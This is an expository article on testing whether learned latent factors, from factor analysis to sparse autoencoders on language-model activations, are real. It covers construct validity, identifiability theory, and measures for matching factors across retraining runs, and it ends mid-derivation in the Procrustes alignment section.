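# Testing whether learned latent factors are real: retraining, outside data and counterfactual tests

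## What a learned factor is, and what it means to call one real

A latent factor is a variable that a model infers from data and that nobody measured directly. Psychologists have worked with latent factors for more than a century. For example, they infer a general mental ability from the fact that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Neural networks now produce far more factors. Some networks compress a set of measurements into a few internal variables. Others decompose the internal activity of a second network, such as a language model, into tens of thousands of factors. A person or another language model then examines the cases where a factor is high and names it, for example "legal language" or "market stress".

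The name given to a learned factor is a hypothesis. It may refer to something that exists independently of the method, or to an artefact, a pattern produced by the method or by chance features of the sample. To find out, researchers can retrain the model with a new seed (the number that fixes the random choices of a training run), compare the factor with outside measurements, check how it behaves around a known event, alter the input, or set the factor's value inside the model and look at the output. These procedures test different claims, and it is easy to treat evidence for one claim as evidence for another.

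### The factor model

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) analysed the scores of 4,395 open language models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark of puzzles that range from spotting sarcasm to naming the shape that a piece of code draws. Each score is the share of multiple-choice questions the model got right. Models that do well on one subtask tend to do well on the others, and the average rank correlation between subtasks is 0.64.

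The factor model accounts for such correlations by supposing that a few unmeasured variables lie behind the scores:

x = Λf + e

For one language model, x is the list of its 19 scores, and f is the list of its values on k factors, where k is smaller than 19 (Kearns settled on five). The table Λ has 19 rows and k columns and holds the loadings. The entry in row i and column j is the rise in score i when factor j rises by one unit. The last term, e, is error specific to each subtask, such as error caused by a confusing answer format. Kearns observed only x. The fitting procedure estimates Λ and the size of the errors from how the scores vary together, then uses these estimates to work out f for each language model.

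The fit gave one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variance that the subtasks share and had the largest loading on 15 of the 19. Ilić and Gignac, who had earlier found a similar factor in results from the same public leaderboard, called theirs "Artificial General Ability". Kearns suspects that the factor is a stand-in for size, because its values rise with the number of parameters in the language model (R² = 0.474). Kearns also fitted the scores after a logistic transformation, which stretches differences near the floor and the ceiling. Two factors of similar weight (41% and 37% of the shared variance) then replaced the dominant one, even in the version of the factor model that left size out. Whether a single general ability appears therefore depends on the scale used for the scores, which is a further reason for caution about treating it as real.

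### From principal components to sparse autoencoders

Principal component analysis (PCA) has no error term e. It finds the direction in the 19-dimensional space of scores along which the language models differ most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. A language model's positions along these directions are its factor values. Kearns objects to PCA partly because, without an error term, variation specific to a single subtask ends up in the components.

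An autoencoder is a neural network that does a similar job and can also capture curved patterns. Its first half, the encoder, compresses x into a shorter list z, whose entries are the factors. Its second half, the decoder, rebuilds x from z. Training adjusts both halves to keep the squared error between x and the rebuilt version small.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces the narrow middle with a different constraint. Its middle layer can be wider than the input, as the primer in *Position* (2025) explains, but only a few entries of z may differ from zero for any one input. In its common form:

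z = ReLU(Ax + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

loss = average over all x of ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The encoder multiplies the input by a learned matrix A, adds b, and applies ReLU, which replaces every negative value with zero. The result is the sparse code z. The decoder rebuilds the input by multiplying each nonzero entry of z by its own column of D, summing the results, and adding a constant c. The first part of the loss penalises bad reconstruction. The second is the sum of the entries of z, weighted by λ, so every active entry increases the loss. Setting λ too low fills z with small values, while setting it too high makes the code lose information. Implementations often also fix the length of D's columns, because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking z and lengthening the columns, without making z any sparser.

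An SAE feature consists of one entry of z, which is its activation value, and the corresponding column of D, which is its decoder direction. The columns together form the dictionary. D corresponds to Λ in the factor model and z corresponds to f, but the proportions are very different. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on a layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. That layer produces vectors of 2,304 numbers, while the dictionaries held 73,728 directions, of which roughly 80 to 320 were active at a time, depending on the setting.

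Those vectors are activations, the lists of numbers that a layer computes for each word or word fragment. Their single entries, the neurons, make poor units of explanation because many of them are polysemantic: the same neuron may respond to city names, date formats and programming terms. The superposition hypothesis offers a reason. It holds that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, and does so by giving each feature a direction of its own in place of a neuron of its own. So many directions cannot all stand at right angles to one another, and reading off one feature therefore picks up a little of the others. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, sets out the algebra. If gⱼ is the strength of feature j and wⱼ its direction, scaled to length one, then

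reading of feature i = gᵢ + Σ ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩ gⱼ, summed over all j other than i

Cross-talk, the summed interference from other active features, stays small as long as few features are active together, and most of the things a text can be about are absent from any given sentence. If the superposition hypothesis is right, an activation vector is a sum of a few directions from a very large set, which is the form a sparse autoencoder (SAE) imposes. Sparsity also helps considerably to single out one set of directions, whereas a dense code would usually fit equally well after any rotation.

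An SAE imposes that form whether or not the hypothesis is right, however.

### How an artefact arises

All these methods return factors from any data. PCA on 20 columns of noise gives components in order of size, just as it does for real measurements, and people can name almost any pattern. Armstrong and Soelberg (1968) demonstrated both points in *On the interpretation of factor analysis*. They took random numbers from a published table and, before running the analysis, labelled them as 50 employees' ratings of their supervisors on 20 traits. They then followed common practice by computing the correlations, extracting principal components, keeping every component with an eigenvalue above one (the eigenvalue is the variance along the component), and rotating the result. This gave nine factors that covered 71% of the variance and were easy to name. For example, the factor named "Fascism" loaded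 negatively on "sensitive" and "democratic" and positively on "responsible".

The nine factors came from chance correlations among the traits. Twenty traits make 190 pairs. With 50 raters, the correlation between two unrelated traits typically differs from zero by about 0.14, so chance alone will give nine or ten pairs a correlation larger than 0.28 in size. The eigenvalues of 20 standardised variables must average exactly one, and chance spreads them around that average. A rule that keeps factors with eigenvalues above one will therefore keep roughly half of the 20, even when the data are random. Armstrong and Soelberg also reviewed 46 published factor analyses from six journals. Thirty reported no measure of reliability, and 21 of the 46 reported neither reliability nor validity.

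Good reconstruction is weak evidence that a model has learned the right factors. In *Derivation of theory by means of factor analysis*, Armstrong (1967) generated data from a simple model with known factors. Factor analysis explained a large share of the variance but missed the factors that had generated the data. Korznikov and colleagues report the same problem for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on artificial data.

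### Construct validity

Psychologists had faced this problem earlier, when they had to say what a personality test measures. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) used the word "construct" for an attribute that people are assumed to have and to show in their test performance. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading the test as a measure of that attribute. In their example, a test X correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when told they have failed an exam. X can be used to predict sweating without anyone knowing what it measures, but the correlation alone does not show that X measures proneness to anxiety, because X might equally measure academic ambition.

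Cronbach and Meehl then add evidence from imagined further studies. X correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. It has almost no correlation with social class or vocational aim, which is evidence against interpreting X as a measure of ambition. The anxiety interpretation is supported to the extent that a theory of anxiety predicts the whole pattern, including the near-zero correlations. They also warn that anyone who regards the factors found by factor analysis as "real dimensions" takes on a heavy burden of proof.

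Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, split the required pattern in two. Convergent validity means that independent ways of measuring the same thing agree. Discriminant validity means that a measure does not agree too closely with measures of other things. Their classic example of failure is a test of social intelligence. Three of its subtests correlated at 0.23 to 0.31 with one another but at 0.29 to 0.48 with subtests of mental alertness, so the results did not support social intelligence as a separate trait. Kearns's dominant factor has a similar weakness. It loads on nearly every subtask and rises with model size, so it cannot support a claim about any particular skill.

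Campbell and Fiske also treated reliability and validity as two ends of one scale. Reliability is agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods as similar as possible, and validity is agreement between attempts by methods as different as possible. Retraining a model with a new seed keeps the architecture, data and objective the same, so it tests reliability.

### Four claims in one word

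Someone who calls a learned factor "meaningful" may have any of four claims in mind, and each calls for its own test.

| Claim | Test | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The factor returns on retraining | Retrain with new seeds and match the factors of the different runs | Whether the factor is an artefact that the method produces every time |
| It tracks something measured outside the model | Regress it on a withheld observable, a measured quantity kept out of training and factor selection | Whether some third quantity drives both |
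| It responds when that thing changes | Follow it through an event window, a period fixed in advance around a known event, or change one property of the input and run the model again | Whether something else changed too, and whether the output depends on the factor |
| The model uses it | Intervene: set the factor's value inside the model and observe the output | Whether the factor's name is right |

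Every row should have random controls beside it. These repeat the analysis on a model or dictionary whose relevant parts are random, to show what score the procedure gives when nothing was learned.

One of these claims can be true of a factor while the next is false. A factor may follow unemployment for years because both follow the business cycle, yet not change when unemployment alone changes. A network may also carry information that its output never uses. Probes are small classifiers that researchers train to read a property from a network's activations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that a successful probe shows that the activations encode the property, but that researchers have reported such successes as evidence that the network computes it.

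*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) makes a related criticism of how SAEs are evaluated. The usual score measures the angle between a decoder direction and a known target direction, but it ignores the encoder, which determines whether the feature ever becomes active. Even a plausible sparse decomposition may not be the one the model uses, and finding out requires an intervention. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's "ladder of causation" puts observing and intervening on separate rungs for the same reason.

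### Data, network and world

The factors that Armstrong and Soelberg named reflected only chance. When a factor does reflect structure, that structure may be in the training data, the network under study, or the world that the data describe. For example, an imaginary network forecasts the next day's returns for 500 shares from recent prices and trading volumes. An SAE trained on its activations yields a feature that rises in the autumn of 2008 and again in March 2020, and an analyst names it "market stress".

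A learned factor may reflect structure that exists only in the data. For example, exchanges halt trading in some shares during a panic, and the data supplier may fill the gaps by repeating the last price. Runs of repeated prices would then mark the crisis dates, and a feature that detects them could reappear every time the model is retrained and correlate well with an outside index of financial strain. But the feature would be detecting how the supplier fills gaps, and it would disappear if the supplier left them blank.

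Structure in the data can also pass through a network that has learned nothing. Violent price swings will produce distinctive activations in almost any network, including one with random weights. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with randomised weights. In many settings, the automatic explanations of the resulting features scored about as well as explanations of features from trained models. One possible cause they discuss is that the input already has a sparse structure, which a random network largely preserves. If an untrained forecaster yields the "market stress" feature just as readily, the feature may reflect something true about prices, and even about the economy, but it is not evidence of anything the network learned.

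The structure may instead belong to the network's own arithmetic. Suppose that sharp price moves produce very large values in an early layer, and that a later layer has learned to damp them. A feature that measures this damping is part of the computation, and setting it to zero would spoil the forecasts. It would be high in 2008 and 2020, but just as high after a stock split that nobody had corrected for in the data, when the recorded price halves overnight and investors lose nothing.

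Stress can also exist in the world without appearing in the other two. If banks stop lending to one another for a week while share prices and volumes hold steady, a network trained on those prices and volumes cannot infer the stress.

The choice of test depends on where the analyst believes the structure lies. Comparing a factor with a withheld measure of interbank lending tests for structure in the world, though the feature built on repeated prices might well correlate with that measure too. Running the analysis on a forecaster with random weights helps separate structure in the data from what the network learned. An intervention tests only for structure in the network, and the damping feature would pass it.

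## When theory says factors can be recovered

Before testing a factor, it helps to know whether the data could determine it. Statisticians call a model identifiable when no two settings of its parameters give exactly the same distribution of observations. In *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) use a simulated coin as an example of a model that is not identifiable. A computer draws a number from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads if the number is above zero. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so more tosses improve the estimate of that ratio but can't determine μ itself. For example, a mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 gives the same chance of heads as a mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 4.

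Factors are usually called "identifiable" in a looser sense, meaning that the data and the stated assumptions determine them up to order, sign and scale. Nobody can tell from the data whether "market stress" is factor one or factor two, or whether higher values should mean more stress or less, but this hardly matters.

### Rotation

The factor model x = Λf + e fails even the looser test when the factors are Gaussian. Assume, as is standard, that the factors have variance one and are uncorrelated with each other and with the errors. The covariance of the measurements is then

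Cov(x) = ΛΛᵀ + Ψ

where Ψ holds the error variances on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Take any orthogonal matrix R (a rotation or reflection, for which RRᵀ = I), and replace Λ by ΛR and f by Rᵀf. The covariance stays the same:

(ΛR)(ΛR)ᵀ = ΛRRᵀΛᵀ = ΛΛᵀ

The new factors Rᵀf also have variance one and are uncorrelated. Because (ΛR)(Rᵀf) = Λf, they fit every observation as well as the old ones. If the factors and errors are Gaussian, the means and covariances determine the whole distribution of the data, so no other statistic can distinguish the two solutions.

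Suppose that four school tests have the loadings in the middle column below, and turn the factors by 45 degrees.

| Test | Original loadings | After the turn |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | (0.8, 0) | (0.566, 0.566) |
| Reading | (0.6, 0) | (0.424, 0.424) |
| Arithmetic | (0, 0.7) | (−0.495, 0.495) |
| Geometry | (0, 0.5) | (−0.354, 0.354) |

Before the turn, the covariance of vocabulary and reading was 0.8 × 0.6 + 0 × 0 = 0.48. After the turn it is 0.566 × 0.424 + 0.566 × 0.424, also 0.48. For vocabulary and arithmetic the two products cancel, so the covariance stays at zero. An analyst who saw the original loadings would name a verbal factor and a numerical factor. If the same analyst saw the turned loadings, they might well call the second factor "general ability", because all four tests load positively on it, even though vocabulary and arithmetic are uncorrelated in this example.

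Rotating the factors does not change the subspace they span, so, as Hyvärinen and colleagues note, the ambiguity is not a problem for anyone who only wants the right subspace. Linear autoencoders have a similar ambiguity. In *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) recall that the usual reconstruction loss recovers the subspace of the leading principal components but determines the decoder only up to an invertible transformation. PCA returns particular axes because it adds a rule (most variance first) that does not come from the data.

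### Non-Gaussian sources

In this section, sources are the unmeasured variables that generated the data, and factors are the variables that a model infers. Independent component analysis (ICA) assumes that the data are a linear mixture of sources, x = As, and that the sources are independent and not Gaussian. For example, two independent sources that are uniform between −1 and 1 fill a square. If the square is rotated by 45 degrees, the coordinates are still uncorrelated but no longer independent, because when one is at its maximum, the other must be zero. ICA can use this dependence to detect the rotation, but it can't detect a rotation of a Gaussian cloud, which is round and looks the same at any angle.

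Hyvärinen and colleagues give a short proof for smooth densities, and with two sources it takes only a few lines. Let g₁ and g₂ be the logarithms of the two source densities, and suppose that x₁ and x₂, the sources turned by an angle θ, are independent as well. The log density of the data is then a function of x₁ plus a function of x₂, so its mixed second derivative must vanish:

[g₁″(s₁) − g₂″(s₂)] sin θ cos θ = 0

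Either θ is a multiple of 90 degrees, which only swaps the sources or flips their signs, or the bracket is zero for all values of s₁ and s₂. In the second case, since s₁ and s₂ vary separately, both second derivatives must equal the same constant. Both log densities are then quadratic, so both sources are Gaussian. The sources can therefore still be recovered, up to order and sign, when only one of them is Gaussian.

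*Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (Forré, 2026) proves that ICA sources remain identifiable under added Gaussian noise of any covariance, provided that the columns of the mixing matrix A are linearly independent and no source contains an independent Gaussian part. The columns can be independent only if there are no more sources than measurements, so the theorem does not cover SAEs whose dictionaries have more features than the activation space has dimensions.

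### Curved mixtures

If the mixture can be any smooth invertible function of the sources, we can determine almost nothing about the sources from their independence, however far from Gaussian they are. For example, suppose an analyst replaces each person's weight with its percentile among people of the same height. These percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100 at every height, so they are independent of height, and height and percentile together still determine weight exactly. The analyst could report height and "weight for height" as the two independent sources, but could also start from weight and compute "height for weight", or start from some blend of the two. Each starting point gives two independent variables that together determine the original data.

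Georges Darmois published this construction in 1952, and Hyvärinen and Pajunen generalised it in 1999. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) describes the version for any number of variables, which takes them in order and replaces each with its percentile given the values of the earlier ones. Knowing the true sources' distributions would not help either, because one can stretch percentiles to match any distribution.

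*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves a sharper version. For any two or more independent sources with a density, there are infinitely many invertible ways to scramble them so that every scrambled variable depends on every source but the joint distribution stays exactly the same. One way is to convert each source to a percentile and then to a Gaussian score, rotate the scores, and convert back. Rotation ambiguity therefore returns even when the sources are not Gaussian.

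Even if a method found the original sources perfectly, a second generator could have started from scrambled versions of those sources, unscrambled them, and produced the same data. Relative to that generator, the method's factors are thoroughly mixed, and no amount of data would show which generator was the real one. Locatello and colleagues conclude that a method needs built-in preferences among solutions and that these preferences have to suit the data, not that the search is pointless in practice.

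### Changing conditions

Data gathered under several known conditions can make the factors uniquely recoverable again. For example, a weight-for-height chart made in one country gives percentiles that are independent of height there. In a second country, where the spread of weights at a given height is different, the same chart will generally give percentiles that vary with height. Requiring independence in both countries therefore generally rules out the chart's percentiles, but keeps the true sources if they are independent in both countries and mix in the same way.

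Hyvärinen and colleagues sketch why this works. In condition t, let source i have the log density bᵢ(sᵢ) + λₜᵢqᵢ(sᵢ), up to a constant, where only the number λₜᵢ changes from one condition to another. Moving from sources to data adds a term for the way the mixing function stretches space, but this term is the same in every condition. Subtracting the log density under condition 0 therefore removes it:

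log pₜ(x) − log p₀(x) = Σᵢ (λₜᵢ − λ₀ᵢ) qᵢ(sᵢ) + constant

The left side depends only on the observed distributions. If there are more conditions than sources and the λs vary enough, the nonlinear problem becomes a linear mixture of the qᵢ(sᵢ), which ICA can separate. ICA recovers qᵢ(sᵢ) rather than sᵢ, though. When Gaussian sources change only in variance, qᵢ(sᵢ) is sᵢ², so the sign of sᵢ is lost.

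The condition can be any observed "auxiliary variable", such as a country, a person or a stretch of time, but according to *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (2018) it must have a strong and diverse effect on the sources. For the imaginary share-price network, calm and turbulent years might serve as the condition if the sources are independent within each period. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) points out that the original guarantees hold only as the sample grows without limit, so it is unclear how much data one would need.

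Factors can also be recovered when each source depends on its own past values. The sources must then be independent of one another across time lags as well as at each moment, which rules out many false solutions. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) instead restricts the mixing function and needs no auxiliary variable.

### Sparsity and the spark condition

Sparsity can also restore uniqueness. Suppose for now that an SAE's dictionary D is known, and call a code k-sparse if it has at most k nonzero entries. A k-sparse code for an activation vector x is unique if every set of 2k directions in D is linearly independent, meaning that no direction in the set is a linear combination of the others. The spark of D is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of directions, so the condition is spark(D) > 2k.

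To prove this, suppose Dz = x and Dz′ = x. Then D(z − z′) = 0. Each code has at most k nonzero entries, so z − z′ has at most 2k. If z − z′ were not zero, its nonzero entries would combine 2k or fewer directions into the zero vector, which the condition forbids. So z = z′.

The directions d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8) lie in a plane. Any two are independent, so codes with one active direction are unique. Uniqueness with two active directions would require four independent directions, but a plane has at most two. For instance, the point (1.6, 0.8) equals both 1.6d₁ + 0.8d₂ and d₁ + d₃.

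The Gemma-2-2B dictionaries that Korznikov and colleagues trained pass this simple count, since twice 320 active directions is 640, far below the layer's 2,304 dimensions. The condition itself is much harder to verify. A dictionary of 4,096 directions with 40 active at a time has roughly 10¹⁷⁰ sets of 80 directions to check, and Wang and colleagues note that computing the spark is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known.

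In practice, the dictionary D is also unknown. If reconstruction is perfect and the data are varied enough, D is unique too, up to the order and scale of its features. Wang and colleagues also fix the order, using a training loss that puts the most frequently used features first. But trained SAEs do not reconstruct perfectly, and the features may not be sparse enough for the theory to apply.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, give a small example of failed recovery in which three features share two dimensions. One feature has an axis to itself, and the other two point in opposite directions along the second axis. If the three strengths are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the layer holds only (0.5, 0.2), because the opposed features nearly cancel. The best SAE of the kind they analyse returns 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the strongest feature looks weak and the third seems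 absent. In their analysis, recovery becomes exact when features are so rare that two are almost never active at once. SAEs with dozens of active features do not meet this condition.

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) give a more hopeful result in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*. They prove that their own training algorithm finds all the true features, provided that the activations are random sparse combinations of the kind their statistical model describes. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) notes that recent recovery theorems for SAEs rest on specific assumptions about the data.

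### Near-identifiability for sparse autoencoders

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) calls an SAE nearly identifiable if two separate trainings on unlimited data from the same distribution must give nearly the same dictionary and nearly the same codes, after reordering and sign flips. Retraining can test this property because the test doesn't require comparing the dictionary with the true features, which are unknown.

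They begin with an impossibility theorem, which proves that the codes for some dictionaries remain ambiguous even when every run learns the same dictionary. Their construction puts two pairs of directions in one plane, for example (1, 0) and (0, 1) alongside (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), with the last two scaled to length one. The point (1, 1) is both the sum of the first pair and 0.745 times the sum of the second, so two encoders can reconstruct it equally well with no active features in common. The dictionary is contrived, since all its directions lie in a space of only k dimensions, and the theorem doesn't establish whether trained SAEs resemble it. But it does prove that two SAEs can have matching decoder directions and still explain an input differently.

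Nelson and colleagues then list four conditions that together rule such cases out:

- The SAE reconstructs every input with a small error.
- The data cover the possible inputs densely enough. Formally, the codes that share a set of active features must fill a region with positive volume.
- Features that occur in the data are distinct enough. Take the active features of any two inputs together; for any code z that uses only these, the squared length of Dz must lie between (1 − δ) and (1 + δ) times that of z, with δ below one.
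- Features occur in varied company. Each must be the only one shared by some pair of active sets, and no two features may always appear together.

The condition on distinctness is the spark condition with a safety margin, applied only to combinations that the data contain. That makes it possible to estimate δ from a trained SAE. Under all four conditions, and some technical ones, matched directions dᵢ and dᵢ′ from two runs satisfy

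‖dᵢ − dᵢ′‖ ≤ 2(1 + 2/α)η, where η = 2√k ε / (ζ√(1 − δ)) and α = √(1 − (2δ/(1 + δ))²)

Here ε is the largest reconstruction error and ζ measures how varied the codes are within an active set. A similar bound holds for the codes, and both bounds shrink to zero as ε does.

The theorem applies only when ε is very small. With k = 40, the SAE would have to reconstruct every input to within about one per cent of the input's length, even if all the relevant directions were perpendicular. The SAEs that Nelson and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M, a small language model, had mean squared errors of 0.148 to 0.179 on inputs scaled to length one. That is a typical error of around 40 per cent of the input's length, so the guarantee does not cover these SAEs, although its conditions do show what to improve.

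The density condition replaced an earlier version that was too weak. Nelson and colleagues found the problem after the paper was accepted, when they worked through the proofs in Lean, a program that checks mathematics. The original condition required varied codes within one SAE's active set, but the proof also requires those same inputs to share an active set in the other SAE. Nelson and colleagues do not claim that features matched in this way are the true ones, or that the match would hold on different data.

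### What the network itself can recover

An SAE can recover the sources only if the network represents them in a usable form. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, study networks trained to predict labels. They assume that the log probability of each label is a weighted sum of the sources, Ws, up to a constant shared by all labels. The network computes m activations h(s) and predicts labels from weighted sums of them, Uh(s). To reach the lowest possible loss, it must match the label probabilities, which requires Uh(s) = Ws. The part of the activations that affects the prediction is then linear in the sources, however nonlinear the mapping from sources to inputs.

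Such a match is possible only if m is at least n′, the number of independent combinations of sources that affect the label.

| Conditions | What the best network's activations contain |
|---|---|
| m is below n′ | In general a nonlinear distortion, from which not even linear mixtures of the sources can be read off |
| m is at least n′ | Linear mixtures of the sources, plus anything at all in directions that the prediction ignores |
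| m, n′ and the number of sources are equal; the label generates non-negative sources; activations are non-negative and as small as possible | One source per neuron, up to order and scale |
| m is at least n′; at most k sources are active at once; the label depends on them through a matrix with spark above 2k | Linear mixtures that determine every source, once the mixing matrix is known |

Only the last row could justify using an SAE, because there may be more sources than neurons. But an analyst who has only the activations must also learn the mixing matrix, which again raises the question of whether the dictionary is identifiable. All four results also assume that training reaches the global optimum.

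### What to expect from retraining

When factors are not identifiable, two runs can fit the data equally well and still return different factors, so disagreement between runs is expected. It does not show that either run failed or that the data lack structure. For example, two solutions that differ only by a rotation can disagree on every factor while spanning the same subspace.

If such runs agree anyway, the data alone cannot be the reason. Something else must be leading them to the same one of many equally good solutions, such as the architecture, the sparsity penalty, the optimiser or a common starting point. For example, PCA on the four school tests would give the same components every time, although every rotation of the verbal and numerical factors fits the data equally well. The solution that the runs share may match the real factors, but more runs with the same setup cannot show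 whether it does.

When an identifiability theorem applies, training runs should agree, given enough data and successful optimisation. If they disagree, there was too little data, training stopped at a suboptimal solution, or an assumption was false. An analyst can check some of these causes directly, for instance by measuring reconstruction error or estimating δ from the dictionary. It is much harder to establish whether the sources are independent or sparse, because nobody has measured them.

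## How to compare the factors of two training runs

Whether two training runs agree depends partly on the measure used to compare their factors. If the factors differ only by a rotation, they span the same subspace, but a score that compares them one by one won't show this.

The method of comparison also depends on what the analyst retrained. Two SAEs trained on the same layer of the same network have decoder directions in the same activation space, so the analyst can measure the angles between those directions. If the analyst retrained the whole network, the coordinates of the two activation spaces are unrelated, so neuron 40 in one run does not correspond to neuron 40 in the other. The analyst then has to run both networks on the same inputs and correlate the factors' values.

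### Matching factors one to one

Cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two directions, is the usual measure of how close they are. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. For vectors of length one, it equals their dot product.

Two dictionaries with F features each give F² cosines, and the analyst needs a rule for pairing the features. Nearest matching pairs each feature of run 1 with the most similar feature of run 2, even if another feature already has that partner. Hungarian matching gives every feature a partner of its own and picks the set of pairs with the highest total similarity. The two rules can disagree, as with these cosines:

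| | Run 2, feature X | Run 2, feature Y |
|---|---|---|
| Run 1, feature P | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Run 1, feature Q | 0.85 | 0.10 |

Nearest matching assigns both P and Q to X. Hungarian matching assigns P to Y and Q to X because this gives a total similarity of 1.65, compared with 1.00 for the alternative. If run 2 has merged two features of run 1, nearest matching may count both as recovered, while Hungarian matching must assign one of them to a different factor.

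The choice may matter little in practice. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) tried both rules on SAEs for GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. Of the features that had a match under at least one rule, 97.8% had a match under both. Nearest matching also takes much less computation, because the running time of Hungarian matching grows with the cube of the number of features. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) needed a few hours on an ordinary processor to match dictionaries of 65,536 features.

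Two features, one from each run, usually count as the same if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7. In a large activation space, random directions almost never match this well. Among 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions, the best match for a given feature would typically have a cosine of about 0.14. In three dimensions, however, there is an 80% chance that at least one of ten random directions will reach 0.7.

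Two directions with a cosine of 0.7 are still far from identical. They are 46 degrees apart, and each accounts for only about half of the other's squared length. To check whether features with close directions also get similar explanations, Song and colleagues had a language model rate the similarity of matched features' automatic explanations from 1 to 10. Pairs with cosines between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.1, and pairs above 0.58 averaged 8.3. However, the top group covers cosines from 0.58 to 1, so its average does not establish that features at 0.7 mean the same thing.

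The number of matches also depends on the cut-off. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised the cut-off, a smaller share of features reappeared reliably for every type of SAE they tried, though the ranking of the types stayed the same. Shares from two studies are therefore comparable only if both used the same cut-off.

Decoder cosines also leave out the encoder, which determines when a feature becomes active. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) therefore adds a stricter count of "shared features". A pair counts only if Hungarian matching selects it on the encoder directions and again on the decoder directions, with a cosine above 0.7 both times. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends also reporting how many matched pairs pass an output test, which compares how editing each feature changes the network's output.

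### The pairwise mean correlation score

Song and colleagues propose a score that needs no cut-off, the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC). It is the average cosine of the Hungarian pairs, ignoring signs. For two dictionaries whose directions dᵢ and dᵢ′ have length one,

PW-MCC = (1/F) · max over π of Σᵢ |⟨dᵢ, d′π(i)⟩|

where π ranges over all one-to-one pairings. Ignoring the sign makes sense for principal components, whose sign is arbitrary. It makes less sense for most SAEs, because their activation values can't be negative. A feature that can only add a direction is not interchangeable with one that can only subtract it.

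Very different results can produce the same average. A PW-MCC of 0.8 could mean that every pair has a cosine of 0.8, or that four fifths of the features return exactly and the rest have no counterpart. Song and colleagues therefore also break the score down by how often features are active, since rare features tend to match less well.

A middling score also doesn't imply that the runs missed the true factors. In one test, Song and colleagues generated artificial data from 80 known directions and trained SAEs with 160 features. The SAEs scored 0.95 when matched against the true directions but only 0.77 when matched against one another. With twice as many features as it needed, each SAE could represent the same direction in several ways, and the representation it learned varied from run to run.

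### Reappearance over many runs

Two runs give only a yes or a no for each feature. To estimate how reliably a feature returns, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 with different seeds. They took one run as the anchor and looked for each of its features in the other 95. A feature's estimated reappearance probability is

p̂ᵢ = (number of other runs with a direction whose cosine with dᵢ is at least 0.7) / N

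where N is the number of other runs. They call a feature stable if p̂ᵢ is at least 0.95, which here means a match in 91 or more of the 95 runs, and unstable if it is at most 0.05, which means four matches or fewer.

With only a few runs, the estimated probability that a feature reappears is too coarse to classify individual features. For example, a feature with a 0.9 probability of reappearing in each run will appear in all of five further runs 59% of the time. With 95 runs, the standard error is at most about 0.05. Song and colleagues found that two or three runs are enough to estimate PW-MCC, which averages over thousands of features.

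The reappearance probability reflects only what the analyst varied between runs. All 96 SAEs received the training data in the same order, so they differed only in their starting weights. If the order had varied too, fewer features might have reappeared.

### Procrustes alignment

One-to-one matching requires each factor from run 1 to match a single factor from run 2. This is too strict when the factors are determined only up to rotation. Procrustes alignment rotates all of run 2's factors together to fit run 1's as closely as possible before comparing them.

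Let A contain the k factors of run 1 as columns, and let B contain those of run 2. The rows must mean the same thing in both. They can be the coordinates of a shared activation space, or a set of inputs that both networks processed (in which case the analyst first subtracts each column's mean). The task is to find the orthogonal matrix R that minimises

‖A − BR‖²

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. This squared norm equals the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of (A − BR)ᵀ(A − BR). Expanding it gives

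‖A − BR‖² = ‖A‖² + ‖B‖² − 2 tr(RᵀBᵀA)

because rotating or reflecting B does not change its norm. Only the last term depends on R, so the best R is the one that maximises tr(RᵀBᵀA).

The singular value decomposition writes BᵀA as UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and Σ is diagonal, with non-negative entries σ₁, …, σₖ called singular values. The trace of a product stays the same when its last factor moves to the front, so

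tr(RᵀUΣVᵀ) = tr(VᵀRᵀUΣ) = Σᵢ wᵢᵢσᵢ, where W = VᵀRᵀU

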